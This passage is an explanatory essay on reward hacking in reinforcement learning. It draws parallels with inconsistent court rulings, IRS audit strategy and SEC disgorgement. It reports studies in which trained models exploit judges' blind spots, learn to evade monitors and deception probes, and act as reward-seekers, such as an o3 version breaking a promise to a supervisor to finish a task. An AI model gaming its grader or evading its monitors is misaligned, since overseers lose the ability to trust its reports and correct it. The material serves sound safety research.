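A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be easier to exploit. One judge gave the correct verdict on 97.9% of ordinary answers and another on 93.3%, yet on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept two of the planted patterns.

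Problem difficulty made the largest difference. All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, compared with about 76% for easy ones. In the version of GRPO used here, which divides by the spread of rewards, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. This fits the earlier calculation that training favours exploits most where honest work seldom succeeds, although the hard and easy problems also came from different sources.

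Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once most samples in a group use that exploit, each is compared mainly with others like it and has little advantage left. Another pattern can then replace the first exploit if the judge accepts that pattern more often and the policy still produces it. This happened in several runs.

These were crude exploits planted in a small model. Newer judges reject most of them, though one 2026 model still accepted one worthless pattern on 85% of problems. For a judge of purpose, the difficulty would be knowing which excuses to test. A designer can measure how often a judge accepts a known trick, but a judge with wide discretion may accept excuses that nobody anticipated.

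### Learning the purpose or the judge's taste

Suppose a judge's verdict matches the designer's purpose on 95 of 100 tasks. One policy always serves that purpose, and another always does what the judge will accept. Both earn the same reward on the 95 tasks, but only the second earns anything on the other five. Training can therefore push a policy only towards what the judge accepts, unless the judge's errors are too irregular to learn.

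A model can learn habits that match the judge's preferences without representing the judge. It can also form beliefs about what the judge rewards and act on them, which researchers call reward-seeking. This differs from reward hacking, because a model may repeat one learned trick without considering the judge, while a reward-seeker behaves well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns the reward. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), which reports joint research by Apollo Research and OpenAI, a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

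The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), describes a way to measure the tendency by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were reversed. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies then behave differently, each doing what its grader rewards.

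They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

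Højmark and colleagues also tried neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version followed the grader's supposed taste more than the early one did, while choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly showed a model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader.

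This is fairly good evidence that training on rewards can teach a model to follow the grader. It doesn't establish whether a judge of purpose would make that better or worse, because the researchers didn't compare kinds of grader. A better judge should reduce the number of tasks on which following the grader's taste and following the purpose lead to different actions. But it also makes a reward-seeker harder to recognize, since the two then look the same wherever the judge is present. Penalizing the remaining bad behaviour may only correct the model's beliefs about what earns a reward. Højmark and colleagues expect the difference between the two to matter most where no grader is present, or where the grader can no longer affect the model.

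### The costs of judging purpose

Each 300-step run in the exposure study needed 76,800 verdicts from small models reading short answers. Referring 5% of those verdicts to a second-order verifier that costs 20 times as much per case would double the cost of judging. If a person also spent 15 minutes on one attempt in every thousand, each run would need about 19 hours of human work. Measuring exposure beforehand takes fewer resources. Lyu and colleagues used about 12 GPU hours for their audits, compared with about 175 for the main experiment.

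Higher verifiers also need someone to judge them. A human court of last resort formally ends the chain, but people see only the cases that reach them. If the first verifier approves an exploit and the policy doesn't mention it, the case goes no higher unless a random audit selects it. Scoring the first verifier on how well it predicts the second-order verifier doesn't solve this, because the first verifier learns to repeat any mistake that the second-order verifier makes consistently.

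A second judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two judges that each miss 10% of exploits will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same exploits. Beigi and colleagues compared their Auditor with a method that looks for disagreement between reward models. With that method, Llama-3.1-8B still gamed the tests in 36.4% of cases, twice the rate with the Auditor. They attribute this to biases that the reward models had learned from the same training data, which kept them from disagreeing.

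The policy and its judge can miss the same problems too, especially if a developer builds both from the same base model. If neither accounts for repeated numbers in a sorting task, the policy may write a function that drops duplicates and the judge may rate it as fully serving the task's purpose. Running the function on a random list with a repeated number would expose the fault with little compute, without relying on either model's interpretation of the task.

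## Inconsistent rulings by courts and by model judges

Judges, whether people or language models, often disagree when they apply the same rule. Courts regard this as a serious failing, since the outcome of a case shouldn't depend on who hears it. In training, disagreement can do surprisingly little harm. It matters more whether the policy can learn to cause the judge's mistakes.

### Disagreement in courts

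American immigration judges can differ widely in how often they grant asylum, even within the same court. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) compares judges' decisions over about six years. In San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. In New York, the rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%. In 2007, TRAC found a similar spread in New York, where judges denied between 9.5% and 91.6% of claims.

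Caseloads explain part of this. Judges see different mixes of nationalities, and some hear more cases in which the applicant has a lawyer or is in detention. But caseloads within one court would have to differ enormously to produce a gap of 90 percentage points. Judges' denial rates also change over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) followed 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims at the end than at the start, and the increase averaged 33 points. Immigration policy also changed, so this isn't a clean test of whether a judge would decide the same case the same way twice.

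The evidence on anti-avoidance cases is thinner. Canadian courts had considered their general anti-avoidance rule in almost 500 decisions by 2024, and the government won about half, according to Perspectives on Tax Law & Policy's *GAAR Two Years Later* (2024). A success rate near half doesn't prove inconsistency, because the parties tend to settle the obvious cases. Split decisions are better evidence, since the judges have the same facts in front of them:

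- In 2021, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled 6–3 for a Luxembourg company that had claimed an exemption under a tax treaty, as Raymer (2021), in *SCC relies on treaty in finding foreign company exempt from paying tax*, recounts.
- In 2023, the court ruled 7–1 against a company that had tried to make money from its unused tax losses, as Schmitz (2023), in *Supreme Court of Canada upholds taxman’s GAAR crackdown*, reports.
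- In the earlier Lipson case, the judges split three ways. International Tax Review's *Is Canada’s GAAR still an enigma after Copthorne?* complains that the analysis seems to come down to a "smell test".

Australian courts disagreed about whether a PepsiCo bottling deal should be taxed as avoidance. Schweppes Australia bottled PepsiCo's drinks, paying a PepsiCo subsidiary for concentrate and nothing for the trademarks. The tax office argued that part of the price was really a royalty, or else that the arrangement fell under an anti-avoidance tax on diverted profits. The trial judge agreed with the tax office, but a majority of the appeal court agreed with PepsiCo. In *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025), all the High Court judges rejected the royalty tax, but they disagreed about the tax on diverted profits. PepsiCo won 4–3, according to IBFD's *PepsiCo Wins Landmark Royalty Tax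 Dispute in Australian High Court*.

Top courts mostly hear hard cases, so these splits overstate how often judges would disagree about ordinary ones. The kind of scheme may also matter. Hwong and Li (2020), in *GAAR in Action*, studied rulings from Australia, Canada and New Zealand and found modest support for the view that judges are poorly placed to identify avoidance when the taxpayer substitutes a lightly taxed arrangement for a heavily taxed one.

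### Disagreement among model judges

Researchers can give a model judge the same case fifty times, which they can't do with a court. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, asking each to choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same judge's most common verdict on that task. On the median task, the rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so most of the instability came from a minority of tasks, including a few where the verdicts split almost evenly.

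The two judges agreed 76% of the time. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. GPT-4o-mini was also biased towards whichever answer it saw first, and that answer won the majority of votes on 21 of the 29 tasks.

This was a small study of older models, and Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of nearly equal quality, which makes disagreement more likely. But other judges have been inconsistent too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations. Average scores vary much less. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini score the same 200 answers per task ten times. The averages varied very little, though by about as much as the gap between neighbouring models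 in the benchmark's ranking.

A model judge can give the same wrong ruling every time, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with human raters.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls a grader's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the task or the answer, such as a particular word. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

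Suppose good work should earn 1 and bad work 0, and the judge flips its verdict at random with probability e. Good work then earns 1 − e on average and bad work earns e, so the gap between them is 1 − 2e. If e is 13.6%, the gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.73. At 30% it is 0.4, and at 50% it disappears. Good work still earns more on average for any e below 50%.

A grader may reject good work and accept bad work at different rates. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap is then 1 minus the sum of these two error rates. Its model predicts that learning slows as the gap shrinks and reverses only if the gap is negative, and its programming experiments found the reversal where expected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two graders on the same set of mathematics problems. A language model accepted 33.6% of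 wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a gap of 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, for a gap of 0.90.

An average gap can hide a serious problem, though. The ten attempts at the delivery task described earlier included four honest successes, four honest failures and two uses of the cache scheme. The table compares a perfect judge with two flawed ones. One flips 20% of its verdicts at random, and the other is wrong only about the scheme, which it always accepts.

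| Kind of attempt | Advantage with a perfect judge | Average advantage with 20% random errors | Advantage with a blind spot for the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +0.60 | +0.36 | +0.40 |
| Honest failure | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.60 |
| Scheme | −0.40 | −0.24 | +0.40 |

Both flawed judges rule correctly on 80% of these attempts. The first judge's random errors multiply every advantage by 0.6 (1 − 2e, where e is the 20% error rate) but don't change its sign. The second judge's blind spot reverses the sign of the scheme's advantage, so training reinforces the scheme. As the scheme spreads, the second judge's accuracy falls to 50% when half the attempts use it and 10% when 90% do, while the first judge's accuracy stays at 80%.

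Egashira and colleagues observed this difference when they trained small models on decimal arithmetic with planted grading errors. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematically rejecting correct answers in one format had the same effect, because the model learned to use another format. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every attempt was earning the reward by about step 50, and the model stopped improving. When the grader accepted any answer containing a certain programming term, the model learned to write imitation code and make up the result. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

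The starting error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made performance collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides only held it back, despite making more errors. As in the exposure study, the outcome also depended on how often the policy initially produced the triggering pattern.

Random errors can do harm too. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula leaves a gap of 0.4. With a fixed training budget, slower learning can also mean a worse final model.

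Error rates can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. With the stronger model, the verifier would have to accept more than 83% of right answers to accept them more often than wrong ones.

### Simulated and real monitors

Wong and colleagues, whose programming and biography experiments were described earlier, compared random errors with patterned ones. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three settings, each time using ten random seeds that changed the order of the training data. In the third, patients asked for medical advice and added a leading question suggesting a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. Answers earned full reward for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and half reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion.

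Wong and colleagues compared monitor errors in the programming setting, where the model could replace the tests. They simulated monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time by randomly flipping some of the true labels, which marked each attempt as an exploit or not. The real monitors were the model judge (Qwen3 235B), which was right about 86% of the time before training, and the probe trained on general examples of deception, which was right about 76% of the time. Yet the simulated monitors at 70% and 90% suppressed reward hacking at least as well as the real ones.

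The real monitors became less accurate as the policy adapted to them. An explanation followed the code in 5% of exploits in unmonitored runs, and in 29% when the judge penalized exploits. The judge missed exploits with these explanations slightly more often, but the link was weak, and the explanations were one of several features that changed.

Evasion also carried over to judges not used in training. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues checked, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three other judges, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The margins of error are wide, and the judges may all have been too weak or have shared a poor prompt. Even so, the policy had evidently learned something about model judges in general, as well as about the one used in training.

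Policies trained with GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B, even though the two judges were about equally accurate before training. These results all come from one small model with a known loophole, and a larger model might find subtler ways to evade a judge.

### Why a lottery is worse for people

An asylum seeker assigned to a judge who grants 5% of claims is not helped by a colleague in the same court who grants 97%. The case is usually decided only once, and the asylum seeker bears the full effect of any error. In the programming setting, each run involved 256 attempts per step for 400 steps, or 102,400 in all. No single attempt matters for its own sake, so random errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

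Consistent mistakes, by contrast, do more harm in AI training than in law. A court that makes the same mistake in every case at least treats similar people alike, and a legislature can correct the mistake. When a model judge makes the same mistake in every case, the policy being trained on its rulings learns to exploit it.

A designer might therefore want to create the kind of lottery that courts try to avoid. Suppose four of five judges always reject an exploit and the fifth always accepts it. The exploit would earn a reward of 1 if the fifth judge graded every attempt, but it earns only 0.2 on average if each attempt goes to one of the five at random. Honest work that succeeds 40% of the time earns 0.4, so training with random assignment favours the honest work. Random assignment works only if the judges have different blind spots, and the carry-over that Wong and colleagues found suggests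 that judges often share them.

Some biases are easy to turn into noise. Shuffling the order of the answers, for example, makes a judge's bias towards the first one random, because the policy can't choose its position. But designers usually keep the wording of the judge's instructions fixed for a whole run, so if that wording makes the judge accept an exploit, it will do so throughout. Switching between several equivalent wordings could help for the same reason as switching judges, though it would add some noise.

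### Repeated votes and panels

The simplest panel is one judge voting several times. This works well against random errors. If each vote is independent and has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of five votes is wrong about 6% of the time. Yagubyan found that it took eleven votes, on average, to match the majority of fifty with 95% probability.

Majority voting makes a model judge more consistent whether or not it is right. If a judge accepts a particular exploit 60% of the time, a majority of eleven votes accepts it about 75% of the time, so the exploit earns a higher reward on average. Always choosing the judge's most probable output carries a similar risk, since it can make an occasional mistake permanent.

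Courts put several judges on a panel partly in the hope that they will notice different things. With models, this hope is often disappointed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine models from seven developers and asked them how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

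k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of extra judges would bring the panel above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had made their errors independently. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

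*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models used as judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. Two judges trained in the same way from different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Retraining the same judge therefore gives a less independent second opinion than using a different model.

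A better panel might combine different kinds of graders. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers that write out a judgment were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that only classify an answer held up well. Running the code adds evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive the submission looks.

### Appeals

PepsiCo's case reached the High Court because the losing side at each stage had a reason to appeal. In training, no party loses when a model judge accepts an exploit, so there would be no appeal unless the designer created a party to argue against it.

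A higher judge is also useful only if it is more likely to be right than the judge below it. The results for GLM 5.1 suggest that a more capable model would be. But GLM 5.1 was also one of the judges whose accuracy fell on exploits learned against Qwen3 235B, so the policy may already have learned to get past the higher judge. Appealing only the cases on which a panel disagrees would miss the errors that the whole panel shares. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, although they didn't always give the same wrong answer.

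### Precedents

Precedent reduces inconsistency by tying later judges to earlier decisions, so one ruling can have a large effect. *Current assessing trends*, by the Canadian law firm Osler, compares the results of anti-avoidance cases before and after an appeal decision called Oxford Properties. By the firm's count, taxpayers had won slightly more than half of the cases before it. Afterwards, the tax authority won 63% in the Tax Court and 86% in the Federal Court of Appeal. These are rough figures from a small number of cases, and other things may also have changed. But if a precedent moves later rulings in one direction, a bad precedent leads later judges to repeat its mistake.

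The same applies to an archive of past verdicts that a model judge consults. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats faulty verifiers as often fixable and wrong answer keys as the more persistent problem. An archive is a kind of answer key, so if one entry wrongly clears an exploit, every judge that relies on it will probably make the same mistake, including judges that would otherwise have disagreed.

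Wong and colleagues came closest to testing stored precedents when they trained a probe on actual exploits from three earlier runs. These stored examples worked best when a new run closely repeated an old one. When the three runs were repeated with the same seeds, no reward hacking broke out, and the policy didn't learn to evade the probe. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed most reward hacking, but the policy learned to change its internal activations to look more innocent. This lowered the probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.32, at least as much evasion as against the probe trained on general deception (0.24).

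## Audit rates and limited review budgets

A designer whose review budget is too small to send every attempt to the best judge has to choose which ones to send. Tax authorities make the same choice, because they can examine only a small share of returns. Economists have a simple formula for the audit rate at which cheating stops being profitable, but that rate can be much too low for training.

### Who gets audited, and what it yields

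The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits very few ordinary taxpayers but a large share of the biggest companies. The rates below come from the IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026). The latest year with complete figures is 2021, because the IRS normally has three years to assess more tax and may still open audits for later years.

| Taxpayer | Share of 2015 returns audited | Share of 2021 returns audited |
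|---|---|---|
| All individuals | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Income of $50,000 to $75,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Income of $1 million to $5 million | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Income of $5 million to $10 million | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Income of $10 million or more | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| Corporations with assets of $10 million to $50 million | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| Corporations with assets of $1 billion to $5 billion | 29.8% | 5.7% |
| Corporations with assets of $20 billion or more | 71.6% | 35.9% |

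In fiscal year 2025 the IRS closed 497,621 audits and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax. It conducted 81% of the audits by mail, but the other 19%, mostly done in person, accounted for $19.1 billion of that tax. Just 281 audits of companies with at least $20 billion in assets led to $8.6 billion in recommended tax, although the companies disputed most of that.

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of auditing individuals with the revenue those audits raise. For 2010 to 2014, the average in-person audit cost $6,418 and raised $14,283 up front, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Comparative Returns on IRS Audits by Income Groups*. Audits of the top 0.1% of earners raised $6.29 per dollar spent, compared with $0.96 for audits of the bottom half.

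But people also paid more tax in the years after an audit, and over 14 years this added about three times the initial revenue. With this included, a dollar spent on auditing people above the 90th income percentile yields more than $12, and a dollar spent below the median yields $5. This is the part of tax enforcement most like training, because the audit changes the audited person's later behaviour. The effect reaches further in training because all attempts come from the same weights, so penalizing one can change every later attempt.

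### Random audits and targeted audits

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the two kinds of audit that the IRS runs. Research audits cover a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, though the number has been falling, and examiners check these returns almost line by line. Enforcement audits mainly target returns with a high risk score and cover only particular issues. The IRS uses the research audits to estimate how much tax people underpay and to fit the formula for the risk score.

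A tax agency needs to audit some returns at random because it can't infer the rate of cheating among all returns from the rate among suspicious ones. Henderson and colleagues used data from past research audits to simulate ways of recovering tax and estimating total underpayment with the same set of audits. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted yield recovered plenty of tax but gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment. Even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias.

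Their own method selects returns at random but gives riskier ones a higher chance of selection, then weights each result by the inverse of that chance. A return with a 50% chance counts as two returns, and one with a 1% chance counts as a hundred. The estimate is right on average but varies more from sample to sample.

### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. A severe penalty can therefore make up for a low chance of getting caught, at least for someone who cares only about the average payoff.

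In the coding task from the first section, honest attempts pass the visible tests 40% of the time and an exploit always passes. Suppose the designer audits each attempt with probability p, and an exploit found in an audit earns −F instead of 1. The exploit earns (1 − p) − pF on average, and honest work earns 0.4. Honest work pays better if

p > 0.6 / (1 + F).

| Penalty F | Audit rate needed | Chance that eight exploits all escape audit at that rate |
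|---|---|---|
| 0 (the exploit only loses its reward) | 60% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 30% | 6% |
| 4 | 12% | 36% |
| 9 | 6% | 61% |

These rates assume that audits catch every exploit and never penalise honest work. If audits catch only 80% of exploits, a penalty of 4 requires an audit rate of 15%. Hard tasks also need more audits. If honest work passes only 5% of the time, the 0.6 in the formula becomes 0.95, and a penalty of 4 requires an audit rate of 19% even if audits catch every exploit.

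Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the chance of punishment affects crime more than changing its severity. He knew of no prominent theory that explained this, but there is a mathematical reason to expect a similar effect in training.

### Exploits that escape the sample

A taxpayer can work out the expected penalty by reading about audit rates and fines, but a policy learns only from the rewards its attempts receive. Many groups of attempts will contain no audited exploit.

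If a group consists of eight exploits and the audit rate is 12%, the chance that the designer audits none of them is 0.88⁸, or 36%. In that case, all eight earn a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights.

An audit doesn't help this group much either, which contains no honest attempt to reinforce. If the audit catches one exploit and F is 4, the average reward is 0.375. The other seven exploits each get an advantage of +0.625, and the audited one gets −4.375. These add up to zero, so if the eight exploits are identical, training pushes the same behaviour up and down by equal amounts. If they differ, training favours whatever distinguishes the seven from the one, which may have nothing to do with why the designer objects to them.

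The correction has to come from mixed groups. Suppose a group contains five exploits and five honest attempts, two of which pass. At a 12% audit rate, there is a 53% chance that the audits miss all five exploits, and each then has an advantage of +0.3. If the audits catch one, the exploits' advantages average −0.2, and if they catch two, −0.7. Over many such groups, the exploits' average advantage is zero, as Becker's condition implies at the break-even rate. But more than half of the groups reinforce the exploit, so an unlucky run early in training could make it more common.

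The original GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards in each group, which shrinks them most in groups where an attempt has received a large penalty. In the same example, the exploits' advantage averages +0.65 in groups where audits catch none of them and only −0.14 in groups where audits catch one. Over all groups, their average advantage at a 12% audit rate is about +0.25, so training reinforces them. The designer would have to audit about 22% of attempts to bring that average to zero. No penalty, however large, would bring the required rate below about 18%.

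*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested limited audits in GRPO, where a weak grader scored every attempt and a strong verifier checked a selected few. Auditing a tenth of the groups failed because the corrections couldn't outweigh the reinforcement of exploits in the other groups. The researchers then added a penalty of 11.5 at the same audit rate. By Becker's condition, this should have been more than enough to deter exploits. If an unaudited pass earns 1, an exploit averages 0.9 − 1.15, or −0.25. Hacking fell to 2.0% by about step 20 but rose to 10.2% by step 40. When the researchers continued the run with a fresh optimizer, the program that applies the updates, hacking reached 44.9% within ten steps.

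How the researchers spread the audits also mattered. In runs that divided by the spread of rewards, the heavy penalty suppressed hacking when they audited individual attempts, but not when they audited whole groups at the same overall rate. This comparison rests on only two random seeds, but it fits the arithmetic. When every exploit in an audited group receives the penalty, the division cancels most of the penalty's size, and the unaudited groups contain no penalties.

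### Payoffs with an imperfect monitor

Wong and colleagues made a Becker-style comparison for their programming task, using the simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. The monitor checked every attempt, so the only uncertainty was whether its verdict was correct. Exploits earned 0.8 points on average, and attempts to solve the problem earned about 1.25.

A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the figures are consistent with a 3-point penalty for each flag. With a 90% accurate monitor, an exploit would then earn an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so they would earn an average of 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25. If the monitor's accuracy fell below about 83%, exploits would earn more than honest attempts. If it stayed at 90%, the monitor would have to check at least 81% of attempts to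 prevent this.

With real monitors, Wong and colleagues varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct answer, and varied how readily the monitor flagged attempts at reward hacking. Small penalties and monitors with low recall did not reduce the hacking. The policy learned the exploit despite an occasional light penalty, without first having to evade the monitor.

The average penalty divided by the rest of the reward, measured over the first 20 steps, reflects both how often penalties occurred and how large they were. Runs with a higher ratio were less likely to end in reward hacking (correlation −0.65). When the monitor was a probe, however, policies in those runs also tended to learn more evasion, a weaker link. Making up for rare audits with heavier penalties can therefore make the audits less reliable.

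### A review budget in tiers

The IRS doesn't begin with an audit. It checks returns for arithmetic errors and compares them with reports from employers, banks and others, of which it received 4.5 billion in fiscal 2025. It closed 987,460 cases from this automatic matching, about twice the number of audits. A designer can divide a review budget in a similar way. Suppose a batch of 10,000 attempts contains 1,000 exploits:

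1. A cheap monitor reads every attempt. It flags 800 of the exploits and, by mistake, 450 of the honest attempts.
2. A stronger judge reads the 1,250 flagged attempts. It confirms 720 exploits, misses 80 and, to keep the example simple, clears all the honest attempts.
3. The designer picks 200 of the remaining 9,280 attempts at random and audits them in depth, with fresh tests, reruns and a full reading of the log.

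If these checks use 1, 20 and 500 units of the review budget per attempt, the total is 135,000 units. Auditing every attempt in depth would use 5 million.

The first two tiers catch 72% of the exploits, which is above the 60% needed when the only penalty for an exploit is losing its reward. The random audits catch very few, but they're the only way in this arrangement to estimate how many the other tiers miss. If they find six exploits in 200 attempts, or 3%, the designer can estimate that about 280 went unpunished. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 100 to about 600.

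If 300 random audits find no exploits, the designer can be 95% confident only that the exploit rate is below about 1%. Training can start to reinforce an exploit even at a rate of 0.1%, and lowering the limit to that level takes about 3,000 clean audits. The designer can also use the randomly audited attempts to retrain the monitor that flags suspicious ones, as the IRS does with its risk score. Flagged attempts are less useful for retraining because they contain only exploits that the monitor can already detect.

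Even deep audits miss some violations. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how the IRS adjusts the results of its research audits for underpayment that examiners miss. The adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. In training, an auditor who tests the finished code but doesn't check which files the agent opened would approve the copied library described earlier, and the estimate of missed exploits would be too low.

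The tiers also have to match in capacity. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) reports that the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than the year before, after losing more than a quarter of its examination and collection staff. FedScoop reports that one official expected the agency might shelve an AI model for flagging returns because it might not have the staff to audit them. Similarly, if a monitor flags more attempts than the stronger judge can read, the extra flags are wasted.

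### What selective review saves

The clearest reductions in auditing come from targeting the tasks where an exploit would increase reward the most. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* used the strong verifier on the eight groups with the lowest pass rates at each step. Combined with a penalty for confirmed exploits, this reduced late hacking to 0.04%. An earlier run that audited every passing attempt, but only corrected its reward, ended at 3.12% and needed about three times as many strong verdicts. Targeting did not work without the penalty. When rewards in the eight targeted groups were only corrected, hacking stayed at 46%, about the same as with eight random groups.

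A low pass rate is good evidence that a task is hard, but an exploit that always passes raises the rate as it spreads. If the designer measures pass rates with the weak grader, a group dominated by the exploit will look like an easy task and drop off the audit list.

A designer can also reduce checking by verifying one answer for a whole group. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes the most common answer to each question and submits only that one to a formal proof checker. On questions and answers the system hadn't seen before, a training step with 128 questions took about 100 seconds without verification, 180 with a model judge and 300 with the proof checker. The system stores every verdict, so verification adds less time as answers repeat. This approach would save less time on long programs, which are seldom identical.

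Checking an attempt can take longer than generating it. *RLVP* (2026) reports theorem-proving experiments in which graphics processors produced a proof step in milliseconds, then waited seconds for ordinary processors to check it. Running more checks in parallel would shorten the wait, but every check would still use computing time.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates grading errors well enough to use less expensive verifiers. That is plausible for random errors, but a blind spot may not show up in a less expensive verifier's average agreement with a better one.

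Designers can also save by generating fewer attempts. A method in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) stops generating attempts for a task once it is statistically clear that they will all pass or all fail, since such groups produce no advantages. This cut costs by about 22%. It would be sensible to still audit a few of the abandoned groups at random, because the attempts at a task may all pass by using the same exploit.

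## Taking back the gain or punishing the exploit

When an audit or a monitor finds an exploit, the designer must decide what reward to give the attempt. A reward of zero takes back the gain, and a negative reward adds a punishment. The designer can also screen the attempt out of training or tell the policy that the exploit is acceptable. For about fifty years, American securities law has dealt with the difference between taking back a gain and imposing a punishment.

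### Disgorgement in securities law

When Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the 1930s to police financial markets, it gave the agency no power to seek money from wrongdoers. But the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) that, starting in the 1970s, the SEC persuaded courts to make wrongdoers hand over their illegal profits. This remedy, called disgorgement, is supposed to take away only the gain. In practice, the awards often exceeded the defendant's profits, and the SEC routinely sent money to the Treasury instead of to investors.

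Two Supreme Court decisions restricted disgorgement. *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017) held that it counted as a penalty, so the five-year time limit for penalties applied. *Liu v. SEC* (2020) allowed disgorgement but limited it to net profits and generally required the SEC to return the money to victims. If a fraud brings in $100,000 and has $30,000 of legitimate expenses, the limit is $70,000. Congress then wrote disgorgement into the statute, alongside the separate penalties that the SEC has been able to seek since 1990.

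Ongkaruck Sripetch and others acquired shares in tiny companies, promoted them, and sold when the price rose. A court ordered Sripetch to repay more than $3 million, according to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court backs SEC in fight over ‘disgorgement’ power* (2026). Sripetch objected that the SEC had not proved any investor lost money. In June 2026 the justices unanimously held that the SEC didn't have to, because disgorgement depends on what the wrongdoer gained. One of their precedents concerned the owner of a tourist cave, about a third of which lay under a neighbour's land. The neighbour had no way into the cave and lost nothing, but still received a third of the profits.

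The same reasoning suits the agent that copied a working software library, whose reward was unearned even if no user lost anything.

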